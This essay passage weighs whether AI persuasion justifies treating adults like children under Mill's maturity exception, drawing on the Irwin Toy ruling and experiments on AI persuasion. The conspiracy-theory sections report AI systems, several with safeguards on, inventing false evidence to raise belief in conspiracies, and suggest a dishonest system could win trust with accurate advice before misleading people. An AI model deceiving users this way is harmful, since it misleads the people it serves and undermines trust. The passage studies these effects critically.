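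Some researchers doubt that recognising persuasion protects people much. *Appendix J Commercial Messages research*, a British review, reports that advertising may influence children whether or not they can tell it apart from other messages. *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing* disputes that there is a "magic age" at which children become able to cope, and cites evidence that they may become more vulnerable in their teens. If that is right, growing up must involve more than learning to recognise advertising.

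Children also differ from adults in self-control. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. The capacity for logical thinking reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, which they define as the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations, reached adult levels only after 18. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* puts full psychosocial maturity in the twenties and describes self-control as especially hard around peers before then. For example, a sixteen-year-old might understand a loan as well as her mother does but still sign for it because her friends are watching.

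Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion only in calm written conversations about policy, with no friends watching and nothing to lose. A system that frightened a forty-year-old man, or made him think he had ten minutes to save his daughter, might bring his judgement much closer to a teenager's. But Icenogle and colleagues say that even young adults may decide immaturely in emotionally arousing situations. The law still lets young adults run their own lives, which fits the threshold view.

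### The Canadian ruling on advertising to children

In *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether facts about children's minds could justify controlling what reaches them. Quebec had banned commercial advertising aimed at children under thirteen, and a toy company challenged the ban. All five judges who took part agreed that the ban limited freedom of expression. Three held that the limit was justified, and two dissented.

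*A Methodology of Expressive Freedom* quotes *Irwin Toy* at length. The majority in that case described children as particularly vulnerable to the "techniques of seduction and manipulation" in advertising. As evidence, they relied on a 1981 report in which US Federal Trade Commission staff concluded that children aged two to six cannot distinguish fact from fiction or programmes from advertising, and believe whatever they are told in advertisements.

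The evidence about older children was mixed, so the Quebec Court of Appeal thought the evidence justified regulating only advertising aimed at children of six or under. The Supreme Court majority agreed that the evidence was strongest for that group, but held that the legislature did not have to protect only the most clearly vulnerable children. The legislature had to make a reasonable judgement about where to draw the line, and the majority found thirteen reasonable.

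A legislature that wanted to protect adults from AI could try to use this reasoning. If divided evidence is enough to justify protecting a twelve-year-old from cereal commercials, large preregistered experiments might seem more than enough to justify protecting adults from a system that beats champion debaters. The majority added that a legislature can support its choice of which group to protect by showing that a clear majority of that group needs the protection.

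The reasoning in *Irwin Toy* does not easily extend to adults, however. The experiments do not show that a clear majority of adults need protection, because changing one's mind after hearing many arguments is not in itself a harm. The court's majority also justified the ban by saying that it covered only advertisements directed at people who were unaware that the advertisements were meant to persuade them. They used adults as the standard, observing that at some point between seven and adolescence children become as capable as adults of understanding and responding to advertisements. Arguing that adults themselves fall short requires a different standard. The relative view offers one, but nothing in *Irwin Toy* supports it.

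The ban also let companies advertise toys to parents, who could judge whether a toy was worth buying. A similar ban on messages to all adults would leave only a guardian to judge them.

Justice McIntyre, in dissent, thought the ban unjustified even for children. He found it ironic that people defend most attempts to limit freedom of expression as good for those whose rights they limit. His examples included the early church, which kept people from reading the scriptures in a language they understood, and the fear that knowledge would make women dissatisfied with their place in society. Both examples involve treating adults as too weak to be trusted with information, so they are better arguments against protecting adults from AI than against banning toy commercials.

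### Whether the inequality lies in the listener

The restricted AI systems provide the best evidence that the gap is not like childhood. When AI wrote shorter messages and replied more slowly, its lead over coached champions disappeared, even though the listeners' faculties were the same. This suggests that the inequality lay in the exchange, and that limiting the system could remove it without changing anyone's legal standing. By contrast, slowing down a toy commercial would not help a five-year-old realise that the company was trying to sell her something.

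Under the limit, AI no longer out-persuades champion debaters, but it is still about as persuasive as they are. Adults have always had to deal with good debaters, and Mill did not regard them as children for that reason.

A defender of the relative view can reply that changing the exchange helps children too. Wilcox and colleagues report that fewer than one in four children between kindergarten and second grade understood the phrase "some assembly required" in a commercial. The proportion more than doubled when the commercial instead told them that they had to put the toy together. The clearer wording did not give these children adult faculties, and adults may likewise do better when AI slows down without having adequate faculties. An adult needs the slower pace because she cannot properly assess 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, which is a limitation of her mind.

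This is correct, but the adult shares this limitation with judges and professors, and nobody called it immaturity before AI existed. It is more useful to compare what the adult and the child each still need once the exchange has become easier. The adult then faces a persuader about as good as a champion debater, and she can manage without a guardian as well as she ever could. The child understands that she has to put the toy together, but she still needs someone to decide whether to buy it and to keep the small parts away from her brother.

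A more worrying possibility is that adults know what children don't and fail to use it. A woman may know that a system is biased and still be unable to correct for the bias, much like the eight-year-old who knows that a commercial is meant to make her buy something. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. This is limited evidence that adults can't use what they know, since people learn from such a label who wrote a message but not that the writer is trying to mislead them. Adults can also use what they know without winning the argument. Someone who suspects a sales pitch can close the window, ask for the contract or telephone her sister, whereas a child who suspects nothing has no reason to do any of these.

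### Systems that nobody has tested

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and later systems may differ. The most important result to recheck is the tie between restricted AI and coached champion debaters. Researchers could do this by repeating the restricted condition with each new generation of models. If a later system won with 55-word messages and a 90-second pause, its lead would have to come from something other than volume, such as a better sense of what would move each listener, and a speed limit would be much less useful.

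Even that lead would not show that adults had become like children. They would be much more like children if a system used methods they could not recognise as persuasion even after someone had explained them, because a small child watching a commercial is in roughly that position. A few months of practice would probably help such adults no more than hours of television help the child. The case for applying the maturity exception to adults would then be stronger than it is now.

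The experiments do not show whether an overwhelming persuader is possible. The AI systems failed to win over about half of the people who initially disagreed with them, and the debates were about policies on which reasonable people differ. Nobody tried to persuade participants of something they found absurd or abhorrent. The conversations were also short. A system that talked to someone every evening for ten years would have about as long to influence that person as parents have with a child, and no experiment has tested anything close to that.

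## Whether people can still be set right by discussion

Mill's second ground for the maturity exception is that liberty suits only people whom discussion can improve. Anyone who wants to extend the exception to adults on this ground has to show that AI persuaders have made discussion useless to them. That would be true if adults clung to whatever an AI system had talked them into, no matter what they heard afterwards. It would also be true if they gave up true beliefs as easily as false ones, since discussion would then change their minds without bringing them closer to the truth.

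### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

The most direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 went on to have a typed conversation with an AI system, usually for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the system to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a system that argued for a theory was nearly always leading people away from the truth.

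The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0 points).

The second experiment repeated this with the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. It promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The fourth experiment used newer models with their usual safeguards. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

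| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Gemini was better at talking people out of theories and Claude was better at talking people into them, so these averages show no consistent advantage for the truth. They come from people who had not made up their minds, and firm believers and sceptics might well have moved less.

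### Correcting people afterwards

Before they left, the participants whom the AI had tried to mislead read a notice that the system might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI system, which had access to the whole earlier conversation and the first system's instructions, and rebutted the false claims.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below the start. One participant initially thought it 49% likely that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That estimate rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

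These people clearly did not cling to what the AI had told them. But everyone who needed a correction got one within minutes, from a system that had access to exactly what the first one had said. Outside an experiment, a company that misleads its customers has no reason to send a second system to correct them, and it could warn them in advance that anyone who contradicts it is lying.

It is also unclear how much of the correction came from discussion. Someone who learns that the last speaker may have lied to her has good reason to believe him less, and she can do so without weighing any arguments. If the notice caused most of the correction, the experiment shows that people respond to a credible warning, which is useful but less than Mill had in mind.

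One result suggests that participants were doing more than reversing whatever they had just heard. In the fourth experiment, people whom the AI had argued *out* of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. But this was an easy test, because the second system had little reason to defend the theory. In a harder test, a dishonest system would rebut true claims while posing as a correction. If that worked equally well, people would be following whichever AI spoke last.

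Someone trying to correct a false belief may also have few facts to work with. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried to correct people within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In samples of 472 and 1,042 people who held or leaned towards a conspiracy theory about the event, a conversation with an AI system lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about cats and dogs, and by about 6 points more than a list of fifteen facts with sources. The conversation therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of the facts alone.

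Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied less on evidence than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often asked people questions and urged them to wait until more was known. Waiting was sensible advice, but the researchers had instructed the AI to talk people out of their theories, and it would have had the same instruction if one of the theories had been true. It also made the serious mistake, in 34 conversations about Kirk, of telling people that nobody had murdered him.

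By "improved", Mill may have meant that people judge better next time, as well as that they hold a truer belief now. The evidence that conversations with an AI improve later judgment is weak. Two months after the conversations about Trump, a gunman was found at one of his properties, and participants whom the AI had tried to correct had about half the odds of saying that most people would never learn the truth about it. But the preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on theories about a later attack on a church in Michigan. In another experiment, weeks of accurate AI help with judging news items left people no better at judging them alone.

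### Whether the truth has an advantage

Averages can hide differences in how people change their minds. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the honest AI shifted fewer people substantially but led more of them to give up the theory almost entirely. One would expect this pattern if true arguments were sometimes decisive and false ones rarely were.

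The fourth experiment found a larger difference in what people were willing to say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant.

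People may be more careful about sharing claims that could embarrass them. If they behave this way with real posts, false beliefs from AI systems would spread less far than the belief ratings suggest. From Mill's point of view, however, this caution has a drawback, because if a woman keeps her new theory about vaccines to herself, her friends can't tell her what is wrong with it.

Other findings are more discouraging. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, and the honest AI 5.1. They also found the misleading AI's arguments slightly stronger and the AI itself more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. (According to one sentence in the paper, the honest AI was rated higher across all four experiments combined, but this contradicts the abstract and may be a mistake.) The misleading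 AI probably did better partly because everyone had chosen a theory they found half plausible, so it was agreeing with them while the honest AI was telling them they were wrong. This explanation is not very reassuring, because a commercial persuader can also choose to agree with people.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they studied conversations about British policy, in which AI was more persuasive than experts, mostly because it made more claims. They asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that a fact-check found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so people's suspicions were almost unrelated to how inaccurate their partner had been.

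Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. The researchers did not randomly assign how many false claims each person heard, so these associations may not be causal. But they fit the conspiracy experiments well. A listener who hears a waiting-list figure in the middle of a conversation cannot look it up, or tell from the figure itself whether it was invented.

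Prior knowledge does seem to help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered thirty questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI system that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the questions students were least sure about, the system persuaded 76% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

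The pattern changed in a later experiment, where the students discussed questions they had answered confidently. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the system persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it gave an answer without an argument, being right made no difference. Conversation therefore seems to have helped people who knew enough to recognise bad arguments, much as Mill hoped. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gap was not visible in the students' first conversations, so the result needs replicating. Even if it is confirmed, people would have the least protection on subjects they don't know, which are mostly what they ask AI systems about.

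### Learning whom to distrust

A listener who can't spot a false claim may still notice that a speaker keeps turning out to be wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving students four conversations with a system that was either right every time or wrong every time. In the fifth, the system always argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

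Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. At the end, 21% of them gave in to the system if it had been wrong all four times, and 67% if it had been right. The other students never learned whether the system had been right. Among them, 48% gave in to the system that had always been wrong and 38% to the one that had always been right, which is not a significant difference.

So adults can learn to distrust a bad adviser after four mistakes, if someone else points them out. In an earlier experiment, they were much worse at working out *why* the system was wrong. They thought it was about as likely to be making errors as to have been told to mislead them. People who mistake lies for honest errors may keep trusting their source about everything else.

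Mill wrote that people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", and that experience alone is not enough because people need discussion to interpret it. These results suggest that discussion alone is not enough either, because people also have to find out when they were wrong. They find out much sooner with advice about a leaking tap than with advice about a pension.

The 67% is also worrying because the students who had learned that the system was reliable were the ones it could most easily persuade to give up a correct answer. A dishonest system could exploit this by giving accurate advice about everything its user can check.

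### Telling the AI to use only true claims

If listeners cannot filter out falsehoods, the speaker might be able to do it for them. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues no longer allowed the ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. They had not preregistered this experiment separately and label all its results exploratory.

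The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments now raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where the system was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory after setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory as well as it could with accurate material and had 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the first cause. On these figures, though, the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. They lowered the effect from 11.9 points to 7.6 (64% of 11.9), and the first cause lowered it from 7.6 to 4.6.

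The instruction did not entirely remove the misleading effect, because people can draw a false conclusion from true statements. A system can correctly say that a government once experimented on its citizens without telling them and that it still keeps many documents secret, and leave the listener to infer that it is hiding something now. Psychologists call this technique paltering. Lawyers and advertisers can use it too, and a rule against false claims would not stop it.

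In the fourth experiment, one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, behaved as if it already had such an instruction. Although the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok nearly always complied, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false. A powerful model can therefore mostly decline to mislead people in this way, but only if the company that makes it chooses to build it like that.

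The maker of such a model has to decide what is true, so Mill's objection to censors applies. It applies less strongly to one company's policy than to a law covering every system.

### Refusing to be persuaded

People who hear that AI systems can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this "stubbornness against persuasion". They compare it to how people who know about faked images can dismiss any picture from a source they do not trust. They worry that AI-driven research may produce true and important ideas that ought to change people's plans, as the theory of evolution once did, and that a public used to ignoring clever arguments will ignore these too.

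Mill's exception covers peoples he thought could not be persuaded, so it fits stubbornness better than gullibility. An adult whom an AI system has misled and then corrected has changed her mind twice, so she can still be persuaded. If fear of AI made her unwilling to listen to anyone, she would be closer to Mill's description than she was when she believed the false claim.

It is sometimes sensible to refuse to be persuaded. Suppose an AI system offers to discuss a question with a listener who is undecided and can't check the answer. She doesn't know whether the system is honest. If it is, it will move her *h* points towards the truth, and if it isn't, it will move her *m* points away. Let *q* be the chance that it is honest. Listening moves her *qh* − (1 − *q*)*m* points towards the truth on average, which is a gain only if *q* is greater than *m*/(*h* + *m*).

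In the first conspiracy experiment, *h* was 12.1 and *m* was 13.6, which gives 0.53, so she should listen only if she thinks the system is more likely than not to be honest. When the system was instructed to use true claims, *h* was 11.0 and *m* was 4.6, which lowers the figure to about 0.29. She would then gain on average even if two systems in three were trying to mislead her. These calculations treat every point of belief as equally important and ignore later correction, but they show that how stubborn she should be depends on what the speakers are like. Rules that make AI systems more truthful would also give people less reason to stop listening.

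MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn trust by forecasting well and giving answers that people can verify, and that this trust might extend to more controversial subjects. They also assume that users in an open market will prefer honest systems. The ratings in the conspiracy experiments count against that assumption, and the students who followed a reliable system into a wrong answer show the danger of extending trust too far. A good record is much better evidence that a system can be trusted on a new subject if its maker has no more to gain from misleading people about that subject than about the old one. Accurate weather forecasts, for example, give people some reason to trust a system about floods, but not about an election in which its owner favors a candidate.

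It also matters whether a person refuses to hear a system out or only refuses to act on what it says until she has checked it with someone who has no stake in the matter. Checking delays her by a day or two and leaves open the possibility that the system is right. Refusing to hear it at all is reasonable when it has already lied to her, or when she has found that she can't hold off acting once the conversation starts, as some people find with salesmen. Treating every speaker the same way, so that her doctor's warning about a lump counts for no more than an anonymous chatbot's, would be hard to justify.

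Someone who refuses for reasons like these is still open to discussion, because a good argument that a particular system deserves more trust could persuade her to change her policy. Discussion cannot improve someone who has stopped believing anybody, but a guardian could do little for her either. She would not believe his advice, and a filter would only keep out messages she already ignores.
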